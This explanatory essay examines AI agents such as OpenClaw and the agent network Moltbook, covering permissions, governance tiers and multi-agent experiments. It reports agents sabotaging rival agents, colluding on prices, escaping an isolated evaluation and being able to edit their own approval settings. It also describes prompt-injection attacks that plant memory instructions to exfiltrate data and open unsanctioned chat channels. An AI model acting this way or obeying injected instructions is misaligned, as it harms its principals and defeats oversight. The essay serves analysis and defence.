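# Whether AI agents should be free to interact and modify themselves outside closed deployments

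## What AI agents are and what the question asks

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs in a loop with other software so that it can plan a step, carry it out, observe the result and continue until the task is complete. Companies use agents to write code and answer customers' questions, and individuals use them as personal assistants. Agents have also begun to exchange messages, hand tasks to one another and read what other agents have posted. Many can rewrite the notes and instructions that guide them. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can in principle monitor and stop all of this, but nobody can do so on the open internet. The dispute is over whether agents should be free to interact and modify themselves there.

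### The parts of an agent

A language model alone turns text into more text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model lists the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent carries out those steps itself. *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* (Cohney, 2026) explains how this works. The model writes a command, the computer runs it and pastes the output back into the conversation, and the model treats that output as though the user had typed it. The model then writes the next command, and the process repeats until it produces a closing message for the user.

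*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is software that runs a loop, turning the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. It may include checkpoints where a human has to approve an action. The scaffold supplies memory and tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service. Under the framework's definition, a system without the loop is not an agent. The framework uses "plans" and "negotiates" to mean that an agent's outputs would count as planning or negotiating if a human had produced them, and makes no claim about understanding or intent. The same caution applies to describing agents as "socialising".

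An AI model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so an agent's memory has to be kept in ordinary storage. In OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that people install on their own computers, this storage is mostly a folder of text files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists. Separate files hold the operating instructions, the agent's persona and limits, the user's preferences, a log for each day, and longer-lasting facts and decisions. At the start of every session, the software copies the instructions, persona and preferences into the model's input. It should load the file of longer-lasting facts and decisions only in the owner's private session, never in a group chat. A sentence that the agent wrote on Monday can therefore be part of its prompt on Tuesday, alongside sentences that its owner wrote, so a saved note can change the agent's behaviour without any change to the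 model.

The last part is permissions, the settings that determine which of the model's commands the computer will run. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes two. An owner chooses whether the agent may run no commands, only those on a list, or all of them. The owner also chooses whether the software never asks for approval, asks only for commands missing from the list, or asks every time. By default, the agent may run everything and the software never asks. The project's security pages call this default, for a machine with one trusted operator, OpenClaw's "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Many people who use other agents also end up letting them run commands without approval because, as Cohney notes, approving each one is slow.

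*Case Study* (2026), which gives advice on deploying OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that the agent inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it. Unless the owner confines it to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, it can open any file the owner can, including the stored keys to other accounts.

A permission setting and a written instruction can look alike but work differently. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, the default text for the persona file, includes an instruction to check before taking public or outbound actions that nobody requested. This instruction is part of the prompt, so the model might not follow it. An approval gate in the harness applies regardless of what the model writes. For this reason, IMDA advises system-level gates for anything irreversible.

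### One agent, one day

Suppose a woman called Ines runs such an agent on her laptop. She is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts.

In the morning the agent reads Ines's mail and finds a friend's suggestion of dinner for four on Friday. The text of every message enters the model's input, and anybody can write to Ines. Cohney gives the example of an email that tells any bot reading it to fetch the user's secret Bitcoin key and send it back. The model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's orders from orders in a stranger's message. This is why Reid and colleagues define a link between agents broadly, as any channel through which one affects another, such as a message or a file that both read and write.

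Ines asks her agent to book a restaurant table for eight o'clock. Her agent messages the restaurant's agent, which has nothing at eight but offers 8:45 with a deposit. The exchange involves two principals and two kinds of delegation, which are easy to confuse. Ines has delegated authority to her agent, which may book in her name, and her agent has delegated the work of finding and holding a table to the restaurant's agent. It is unclear how far her agent's authority extends, because Ines never mentioned deposits, a later time, or whether the restaurant may have her phone number.

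Reid and colleagues use "authorisation" to mean ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from a principal. They add that an agent that starts other agents should generally give them only some of its own permissions. If Ines's agent launched a helper to compare menus, the helper would need access to a web browser but not to her bank card. Ines can switch off her own agent and the helper, but these measures do not let her inspect or stop the restaurant's agent, which is holding her table.

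Dealings like these already happen. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* reports that the developer AJ Stuyvenberg had an OpenClaw agent email car dealers for several days and got $4,200 off the price of a car.

In the evening the agent saves a note: *Ines likes to eat late. Small deposits are fine without asking.* The first sentence records a preference, but the second expands the agent's authority, so next time it may pay a deposit without asking her. Self-modification is any lasting change an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or model weights. Saving this note is a modest example, and changes to code or model weights are much more fundamental.

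Suppose the sentence about deposits began as a friendly remark in the restaurant agent's message. An outsider has then changed how Ines's agent behaves, and the change survives a restart. IMDA describes a slower version of this attack, in which an attacker plants two instructions in an agent's memory. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and the second is to export any consolidated dataset to an outside backup. Each looks sensible alone, but once both are in memory, the agent sends the data outside the organization the next time it prepares a financial report. Contact with strangers and self-modification are separate activities, but each makes the other riskier, because an agent that does both can save a stranger's text to memory and keep acting on it.

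### Connection standards and the arrival of OpenClaw

Two open standards cover most of the ways agents connect to other systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data such as a calendar or a database. The Model Context Protocol project compares it to a USB-C port, which fits many devices, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its developer kits. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), its first stable version followed in March 2026 and more than 150 organisations now back it. An agent that uses A2A can publish an "Agent Card" listing its skills, address and security requirements, which another agent reads before opening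 a task. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of an agent working for a restaurant manager who is short of an ingredient. The agent reads the stock list through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for quotes through A2A, and a separate payment protocol then proves that somebody authorised the purchase. Unlike a tool, which has a described input and output, a supplier's agent may suggest a substitute, ask a question or pause the task until it gets approval, and it decides internally how to do the work.

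With the standards, such contact takes less work and is easier to check. A signed Agent Card, for example, lets the reader verify that nobody has altered it, though the signature is no evidence that the agent behaves well. Agents can also interact without the standards, as Stuyvenberg's agent did when it dealt with the car dealers by email.

For most of the public, OpenClaw was the first agent of this kind. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a hobby project. Users give it orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The software runs on their own machines and typically sends its text to a commercial model for the reasoning. According to freeCodeCamp, in late January 2026 it passed 100,000 stars, a sort of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. In the same weeks, many OpenClaw agents joined Moltbook, a social network meant only for agents.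 By 15 February Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had commented on a vague Super Bowl advertisement for a company that promised an easy version of OpenClaw. He suspected the product was vaporware but still found the speed of the hype remarkable. The same month Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the software would move to an independent foundation. That foundation, now an American non-profit, counted 4.5 million new installations a week in July by OpenClaw's own figures, which do not measure how many people still use the software. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reported that version 2.0 followed in September, with changes to memory, security and collaboration.

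Self-hosting matters here because it changes who approves an agent's use. A company usually needs approval from its own risk and compliance staff before it lets strangers use an agent. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and that public-facing agents worked under tight limits. Consumers, they write, can "self-approve". If their sample is typical, the agents with the broadest remit have the fewest people overseeing them.

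### Three permissions

The OpenClaw foundation sums up its view of who should decide with the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules." That position is coherent for what happens on the owner's machine, but the messages an agent sends leave that machine. Whether agents should be "free" is a question about three permissions, and the owner's authority extends further for some than for others.

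Permission to interact covers exchanges with other agents in the course of a task, such as the booking. Inside one company, a single manager can grant it for both agents. Between Ines and the restaurant, each side can grant it only for its own agent, and a service that carries the messages may also require its own permission. When Tencent's WeChat opened messages and calls to the assistants built into phones, it used what the Agentic AI Foundation calls "dual authorization", so that one party's consent is not enough. The natural conditions on this permission come from the task, such as a spending limit, a list of acceptable counterparties, or a rule about which personal details the agent may share.

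Fraternising is exchange that no principal's task calls for, so those conditions don't help with it. Nobody can limit an agent to what its job requires if there is no job. An owner who connects an assistant to Moltbook lets it fraternise, often out of curiosity, and the limits have to apply instead to what the agent may disclose, read, and remember afterwards. The OpenClaw persona template contains one such limit, against leaking private matters into shared spaces, but it is a line of prompt text and has the weakness already described.

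Many owners have unknowingly given their agents permission to modify themselves. The last line of OpenClaw's default persona file reads, "This file is yours to evolve," and the only condition is that the agent tell the user after making a change, with no approval needed beforehand. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from a research group that ran several of them, describes agents that install the tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn. Much of the agents' usefulness comes from these abilities, and an owner who had to approve every edit would lose a good part of it. But the people who receive an agent's messages haven't consented to any of this, and they can't know whether the agent they dealt with last week still runs on the same instructions.

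### Four meanings of "permitted"

When people say an agent is "permitted" to do something, they can mean at least four things: that the act is technically possible, that the agent's owner allows it, that the platform where it happens allows it, or that it is lawful.

The first and third differ on Moltbook. The site gives human visitors no buttons for posting, since posting is for agents, but Cohney points out that nothing stops a person from typing an agent's commands by hand. The owner's permission can also be missing. On its default settings, Ines's agent could email her employer without her agreement, even though her email provider would carry the message and it might break no law. IMDA addresses this gap by asking that users accept the risks of broad access through an intentional decision rather than through defaults they overlooked. Lawfulness does not depend on what the parties to a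 conversation want. A data protection statute can prohibit Ines's agent from collecting other people's personal data from a website even if she allows it and the website tolerates it.

People arguing about agents often switch between these meanings. An owner's right to run whatever software she likes supports permission in the second sense, but it does not settle whether a restaurant, a social network or a legislature must tolerate the results. A legal ban does not make anything technically impossible, least of all for software already on private laptops.

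Self-modification can also let an agent change what its owner allows it to do. OpenClaw keeps an agent's approval settings in a file on the same computer that runs its commands. An agent with its owner's full privileges and no sandbox can edit that file, so the owner's limits hold only as long as the agent doesn't change them. IMDA therefore wants the kill switch, network rules and logs kept where the agent can neither open nor edit them, and does not consider an agent contained if it can disable them.

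## Where a walled garden ends and an open environment begins

Ines can switch off her own agent but not the restaurant's. A company that runs both sides of an exchange can switch off either agent, and people often call its system a "walled garden". The phrase has two meanings, and people who start out arguing about one often end up arguing about the other.

### Closed to competitors or isolated for safety

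Writers on markets use "walled garden" for a platform whose owner decides which outsiders may do business there. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) use "agentic walled gardens" for closed systems that a few dominant providers control, much like today's app stores. They contrast these with a "web of agents" that any agent could join. Their example of a walled garden is Meta, which in March 2025 gave businesses on Facebook and Instagram free service agents that only users of Meta's platforms can reach. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) applies the term to Amazon's Bedrock Marketplace and OpenAI's GPT Store.

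The motive for such a wall is largely commercial. According to *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025), outside agents threaten the income that large platforms earn from users' attention, and could replace the platforms as gatekeepers. The wall may still benefit users because, as Rothschild and colleagues note, its owner can screen out fraudulent agents and offer insurance against mistakes.

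In writing about safety, the wall limits what agents can reach and affect. Dasey uses the term this way in *AI Without a Leash (2 of 3)*, a 2026 newsletter essay that describes OpenClaw's move "from walled garden to wild west". Dasey compares Moltbook with Smallville, a Stanford experiment with 25 agents in a virtual town. Smallville's agents organised a Valentine's Day party inside the simulation, while some agents on Moltbook also had access to their owners' email and financial accounts. Dasey gives no sources for the more dramatic Moltbook events reported in the essay, but the difference in access doesn't depend on those events.

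Amazon's marketplace is closed in the commercial sense but not isolated. Its terms restrict automated access, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard is forming in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity under which an agent needs the platform's authorisation as well as the user's. But according to Reid and colleagues, major retailers run systems in that marketplace that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, and real customers pay those prices.

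A market can also be isolated while admitting rival companies. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), proposes such a market. Agents in it would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and people would check payments, code and outgoing messages before these took effect elsewhere. Each agent would need a verified legal owner and would have to meet minimum safety standards.

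The distinction matters because much of the case against walled gardens is about competition. Pattison and colleagues want users' agents to be able to get past platforms' walls. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) also supports this, in the hope that agents will end platform lock-in. Somebody can agree with both and still think that a laboratory should keep its test agents off the internet. Blocking rivals' agents also doesn't make a platform's own agents safer. For deciding what agents may do, the useful definition of a walled garden is a deployment in which one organisation governs every agent and can see, stop and alter all of them.

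### Three tiers of common governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | What binds any two agents | Basis of trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walled garden ("singular governance") | One organisation's rules | Provenance: the organisation knows each agent directly | That organisation |
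| Shared-rules environment ("federated governance") | A framework that every participant has accepted | Mediation through the framework | Each organisation for its own agents, and the framework for what passes between them |
| Open environment | No guaranteed common rules | Verification, or no trust at all | Each organisation for its own agents; anything more takes collective action |

A walled garden can be large. A company's agents might sort staff IT requests, reset passwords and pass harder cases to other agents. Renting the model from a supplier doesn't change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the company and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

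In a shared-rules environment, no participant has direct access to another's agents, so participants must rely partly on a contract and common technical systems. Similarly, a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both countries follow a common framework. Even two divisions of one firm may need such a framework if each has its own agents and interests.

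In an open environment, an organisation can't know in advance whether a stranger is honest, whom it works for, or even whether it is an agent. Reid and colleagues see two ways to operate there. An organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow job with few tools, so that a hostile stranger can't do much with it. Or it can keep a general-purpose agent and rely on standards and public services that other organisations have voluntarily adopted. Most of those services are still immature.

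The word "minimum" makes this scheme cautious. If ninety-nine agents belong to one company and the hundredth belongs to a stranger, the company no longer has a walled garden. That is a sensible warning, since the stranger's agent may be the one that causes trouble, but it is a coarse description, because a company with one anonymous caller ends up in the same tier as Moltbook. The scheme works better for individual links between agents than for whole deployments, and Reid and colleagues themselves call the boundary that each link crosses the central variable for governance.

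### Origin and permeability

Three months before their proposal for an insulated market, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggested a different way to sort these settings in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They place the "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, on two axes. The first is origin, which is whether somebody builds the economy deliberately, for example to run safe experiments, or it arises spontaneously as many people adopt agents. The second is permeability, the extent to which events inside the economy can affect the world outside, and vice versa.

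Whether a market is planned or spontaneous is independent of how permeable it is, so a planned market can be permeable. In a market that is both spontaneous and fully permeable, agents take part in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues think current trends lead roughly to this outcome unless somebody intervenes.

Citing the economist Thomas Schelling, they also call permeability a collective property, which results from human choices but isn't controlled by any single actor. Suppose that ten firms' agents trade in a market with its own currency, which the paper suggests as a way to keep financial trouble from spreading outside it. If one firm exchanges the currency for dollars and pays its suppliers from the proceeds, a crash in the market can hurt those suppliers, even if the other nine firms never exchange theirs. Those nine also have a reason to start doing so, because earnings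 that never leave the market are of little use. Closing the boundary again would take an agreement among all ten. Permeability also depends on how much of the economy runs through the market, which none of them decides.

This argument fits markets with many owners much better than it fits a laboratory, where a developer who owns every machine in a test cluster can disconnect it without asking anyone. The paper also describes permeability as a "controllable design variable", which is consistent with the collective claim only if participants control it jointly, by agreeing on guardrails that lower it. Even then, they can lower it only so far, because the paper notes that a fully sealed market would be useless. The economic case for permeable boundaries starts from that limit.

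The tiers depend on who can act on the agents, while permeability depends on what can cross the boundary. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has run a trial in which agents detect network outages and move critical applications to healthy hardware. The trial is a walled garden because one company governs all the agents, but it is permeable because a mistake could interrupt service for customers. A sealed test site where several companies' agents interact has many owners but very little permeability. Safety therefore depends on at least these two factors, and having a single owner secures only control over who can act on the agents.

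The two groups of researchers largely agree on origin. Tomašev and colleagues want guardrails set in advance, since agents may act too quickly for people to supervise them in real time. Reid and colleagues expect monitoring and emergency stops to be cheaper to set up while open environments are forming, and perhaps impossible to add once large numbers of agents depend on those environments.

### Who can do each job for every agent present?

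Neither scheme says directly how to classify a particular deployment, but Reid and colleagues also describe four governance practices that come under strain when agents interact. They become a test if, for each one, an owner asks who can carry it out for every agent present:

- **Attribution:** who can trace an outcome to the agents that caused it and the principals behind them?
- **Authorisation:** who can confirm that each agent is acting within a mandate from its principal?
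- **Oversight:** who can see what the agents are doing, understand it and step in?
- **Evaluation:** who can test whether the agents are fit for purpose together, both before launch and afterwards?

If the answer is always the same organisation, the setting is a walled garden. If several organisations are involved but a common framework lets them do these jobs between them, it is a shared-rules environment. If an agent belongs to an owner whom the others cannot identify or hold to any rule, the setting is open wherever that agent is involved. The test shows who can do these jobs, but they may still do them badly. A company may have full authority over its agents and still rely on tired reviewers who approve every request without thinking.

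Suppose Ines's agent asks a retailer's automated help desk for a refund on a kettle. The retailer runs every agent on its side and may regard the system as a walled garden. It can trace what its own agent did, but not what Ines's agent read before asking. Checking her password doesn't show whether she wanted a refund or her agent came up with the idea. Her agent keeps running after the retailer ends the chat, and the retailer may have tested the help desk only with human customers.

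The right tier depends on who is calling. Reid and colleagues put a service for trusted customers who have agreed to its terms in the shared-rules tier and unauthenticated callers in the open tier, so the same help desk can be in both. Requiring a login would move some callers from the open tier to the shared-rules tier, provided they keep to the terms. Requiring agents to declare themselves would do less, because an undeclared agent can use the page meant for people, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from machines. It is safer for the retailer to limit what the help desk can do for any caller.

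A marketplace with entry rules is the standard example of a shared-rules environment. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000, then realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent, which checked the limit only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't reverse the deal alone because the seller already has a commitment. A marketplace can offer a dispute process and a cooling-off period, which strangers on the open internet wouldn't have by default. It can also keep a shared log, watch for patterns across all the sellers, and have participants test their agents together.

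All of this applies only to agents that have registered. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* points out that an agent can use a website's ordinary pages as a person would, so many agents may be using a platform that provides no access for them. Pattison and colleagues add that agents can work through a browser in which the user has already logged in, which makes them hard to distinguish from the user. A marketplace can forbid this in its terms, which may help it in court, but it can't trace, oversee or test agents it doesn't know are there. The marketplace is therefore a shared-rules environment for registered sellers' agents but closer to an open one for undeclared shopping agents, regardless of its terms.

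**The test cluster.** A developer runs a group of agents on its own machines and mistakenly believes that they have no connection to the internet. Until an agent uses that connection, the developer can do all four jobs for every agent present, so the cluster still meets the test for a walled garden. But it is more permeable than the developer thinks, because permeability depends on what could cross the boundary. Classifying the cluster by tier would not reveal the danger at this point.

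Once an agent leaves a closed deployment and interacts with another organisation's systems, that organisation's logs hold part of the record of what it did. Nobody there authorised the agent, and the developer tested it on the assumption that the cluster was sealed. The developer can still shut down its own machines if it notices in time, but it can't undo what the agent has already done elsewhere. In July 2026, agents left an OpenAI evaluation that was supposed to be isolated.

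Reid and colleagues describe a related failure, "substrate escape", in which an outsider induces an agent to use a channel that its owner doesn't govern. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated this with OpenClaw. Its researchers hid instructions in material the agent processed and got it to create a new chat connection that its owner hadn't set up. The agent then accepted and answered messages from a Telegram bot the researchers controlled.

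When Ines lets her agent post on Moltbook, a public forum, she can do the four jobs only for her own agent. For the other agents, attribution fails almost at once. A commercial service can issue identities to the agents it hosts, but nobody does this for agents that people run on their own computers, and identity systems that might do so are not yet widely accepted. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could connect more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, roughly 90 agents per person. At one time the site also let anyone edit an existing post without logging in, so a post that was harmless when Ines checked it could be dangerous by the time her agent read it.

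Reid and colleagues use Moltbook to illustrate failures in both tiers. It has an operator, as a shared-rules environment does, but the operator can't connect agents to their owners, so it has little means of holding those owners to any rules. It can remove a post or an account but can't stop software on Ines's laptop, and if harmful instructions spread from the forum to other services, no single operator could stop them.

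### How a deployment changes tier without a decision

An owner's choice settles a deployment's tier at launch, but other people's choices can change it later. Although Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the shared-rules or open tier by choosing to operate there, their own warnings about help desks and substrate escape suggest that it can end up there without choosing to. A retailer whose help desk dealt only with people last year may now be dealing with agents, even if it hasn't changed its own software. A supplier can cause the same shift by having an agent answer emails that a person used to answer.

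Agents can also extend the boundary themselves. In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment by the non-profit Sage, agents from several AI companies share a digital environment. Sage gave them the task of interacting with agents outside it, and they set up many of the channels for doing so. They built a public contact page for other agents on GitHub and listed themselves in online directories of agents.

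Reading is the least visible way for the tier to change. A market-research agent that collects forum posts may be reading text from other agents, which already links it to them under Reid and colleagues' broad definition. Tools raise the same problem. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents through the MCP connection standard, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

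On a strict reading, a company whose agents browse the web or use outside tools may not have a walled garden. That seems too strict for an agent that only takes in text and cannot act outside, but incoming text can still change what the agents inside do. Reid and colleagues describe one safeguard in which a separate agent, with no permission to act, reads the outside material and passes on only a paraphrase. Even if that agent tries to follow a hidden instruction, it has no tools to carry it out.

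## How agents communicate, coordinate and socialise

Knowing who owns two agents is not enough to judge an exchange between them, because agents can work against each other even when they share an owner and can deal honestly when they don't. It also helps to know whether their principals asked for the exchange and can see it.

### Four kinds of exchange

Communication, the broadest term, covers anything one agent writes that reaches another agent's input, whether or not it changes what either agent does. Coordination means that agents adjust their actions to one another to achieve a result. Collusion is coordination that works against a principal, a third party or the rules of the setting. Fraternising is exchange outside any task.

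| Exchange | Did the principals ask for it? | Can they see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Usually, as part of a task | Usually, in the agents' logs |
| Coordination | Yes, or at least for the result | Usually, though often only afterwards |
| Collusion | Often not | Often not, or not in a form they would recognise |
| Fraternising | No, though an owner may have allowed it | Yes on a public forum, often not in private messages |

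An owner who can read an exchange between agents can correct it, or forbid it if she never asked for it. Exchanges that nobody requested and nobody can read are the hardest to control. Knowing whether an exchange was requested and can be read isn't quite enough to identify collusion, because two shopkeepers may ask their agents to fix prices and read every message themselves. Whether an exchange is collusion also depends on who loses from it.

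Many real exchanges between agents fall somewhere between communication, coordination and socialising. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples from experiments on groups of the company's own models. In one, a listener agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The listener adjusted to the scouts, but the scouts followed a script and did not adjust to the listener, so this is closer to communication than to coordination. It would become coordination if the scouts chose what to survey next based on the listener's decisions.

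Communication is harder to distinguish from collusion in a pricing game from the same work. Three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is plainly collusion. But when Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Sellers ordinarily want their prices posted, and anyone can read them. If the matched price is above the competitive price, customers lose as much as they would from a secret agreement, but there are no messages to prove that one was made.

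Whether an arrangement is coordination or collusion can also depend on whose interests count. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about one another. The agents soon began to sabotage their rivals, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs still ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers dropped their instructions and let the winner's version stand. If three different users had given those instructions, two of them would not have got what they asked for. In many of the truces across models, the agents also asked for a human to step in, which is the best reason to call those truces coordination.

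The boundaries of fraternising are also unclear. Suppose Ines's agent, having booked her table, asks the restaurant's agent which model it runs on. The agents had to talk to make the booking, but they didn't need that question, so they have moved from ordinary communication to chat. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* mentions a community that agents on Moltbook created for reporting the site's bugs. If no owner asked for it, that is fraternising, but it served a shared purpose, as coordination does. In Anthropic's "writer's workshop", agents criticised one another's stories, which looks like socialising, but the company had told them to.

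Other exchanges could be read as either fraternising or collusion. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security firm Wiz on the site's exposed database, describes 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some contained OpenAI API keys, the codes that let software use an account at its owner's expense. An owner whose key leaks this way is harmed by a conversation he neither requested nor knew about. But this is careless fraternising, not collusion, unless the agents shared the key to pursue a joint aim.

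Agents can also act alike without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a programming project at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop", apparently because they ran on the same model in almost the same circumstances. Uniform behaviour is therefore poor evidence that agents have communicated.

### Coordination that the principal asked for

Anthropic also tested whether agents that communicate with one another find more security flaws in software than agents that work alone. The company ran every agent and had asked for the communication, so this was sanctioned coordination in a closed setting. It gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine, access to a shared forum and the same prompt to search 15 open-source projects. The agents had to review one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was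 new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents in parallel, each assigned to a different section of the code.

With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the fragments of text developers use to measure and price a model's work. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or roughly 310,000 per flaw. With the model Opus 4.8, the coordinating group found 41 flaws.

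Much of the group's advantage came from where it searched. About half of the 266 flaws it found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to search. Within those directories, the cost per flaw was about the same for both methods. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the group's forum from the effect of its freedom to choose where to search, so 45 agents with the same freedom and no forum might have done as well.

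The forum may still have helped. Agents in the group built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that can afford both has a reason to use them together.

Searching for flaws suits a group because one agent missing a flaw doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also tested groups without that advantage, asking 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were all bad. In groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but only because each agent kept largely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and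 merged their changes. Appointing one agent as chief executive or assigning roles in advance made little difference.

Discussion can even make a group worse than a single agent. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent had favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Each group had all the facts between its members, but the agents either didn't share them or gave way to the apparent consensus.

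### How a convention spreads without a plan

In Anthropic's tests somebody had set the group a task. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, asked whether agents would settle on a common habit when nobody had asked the group for one. They used a "naming game", which researchers had earlier played with human volunteers. The standard version had 24 agents, all running on the same model, and ran as follows:

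1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent sees ten letters in shuffled order, along with a record of its own last five games: what it chose, what its partner chose, whether they matched, and its score.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
5. The result goes into each agent's record, and the program picks another pair.

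The prompt instructed each agent to maximise its own points and didn't mention that it belonged to a group, so each agent was rewarded only for agreeing with its current partner.

Early games mostly fail, since each agent starts with an empty record and picks more or less at random. Agreement then depends on how agents respond to success and failure. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 kept a letter after a first success 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. If one of the ten letters happens to succeed slightly more often than the rest, more agents have it in their records and choose it again. The next pair is then more likely to match on it, which adds it to still more records. With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter by round 15. Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200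 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

The groups favoured some letters over others. In the two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents with no history picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third game the figure was 56.3%, and the groups went on to favour M. This happened because agents treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing the agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed this preference.

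Ashery and colleagues tested whether a settled convention could be overturned. They filled every agent's record with successes on one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. An ordinary agent that meets a committed one loses points and becomes more likely to switch. It goes back if its next few partners all play the old letter, but if enough of them play the new one, because they are committed or have just switched, the new letter starts to earn points and the whole group adopts it.

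The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's letter ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. Fewer were needed to overturn the letter that a model's groups tended to avoid, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned that letter without any committed agents. Ashery and colleagues cite comparable experiments with people that put the threshold at about 25%.

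The experiment used small, uniform groups of models that are now old, and they chose between meaningless letters. Ashery and colleagues recommend testing mixed groups and norms that matter. But the experiment shows that a shared habit can arise from private incentives and a short memory, and that enough stubborn participants can replace it.

### Moltbook's agents and the people behind them

Moltbook is the largest public case of agents socialising. According to Digital Watch's *Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and he has said that an AI wrote all of its code. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent takes part. The agent installs a file with instructions to check in with Moltbook every 30 minutes. At each check-in, it downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it, such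 as reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. The agent's owner may have asked it only to join.

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within five days of Schlicht starting work on it, and beSpacific's *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent* put the total above 2.8 million by late February. Few of these agents took part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented at least once by 6 October, about 12% of the 1.5 million and under 7% of the later total.

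The average of about 90 agents for each of Moltbook's 17,000 human owners is misleading because a few people running scripts probably account for most of the agents. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports a Wiz researcher's claim that he could register a million agents in minutes, and Digital Watch mentions a report that one agent had registered hundreds of thousands.

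Wiz got its count of owners from Moltbook's database, which anybody could open with a key left in the website's public code. Besides the private conversations, the database held 35,000 email addresses, as well as login tokens that would let anyone post as any of the 1.5 million agents. The first fix, on 31 January, stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive records, but they could still rewrite posts. The maintainer fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Nobody can say how many of the posts from those first days an outsider wrote or altered.

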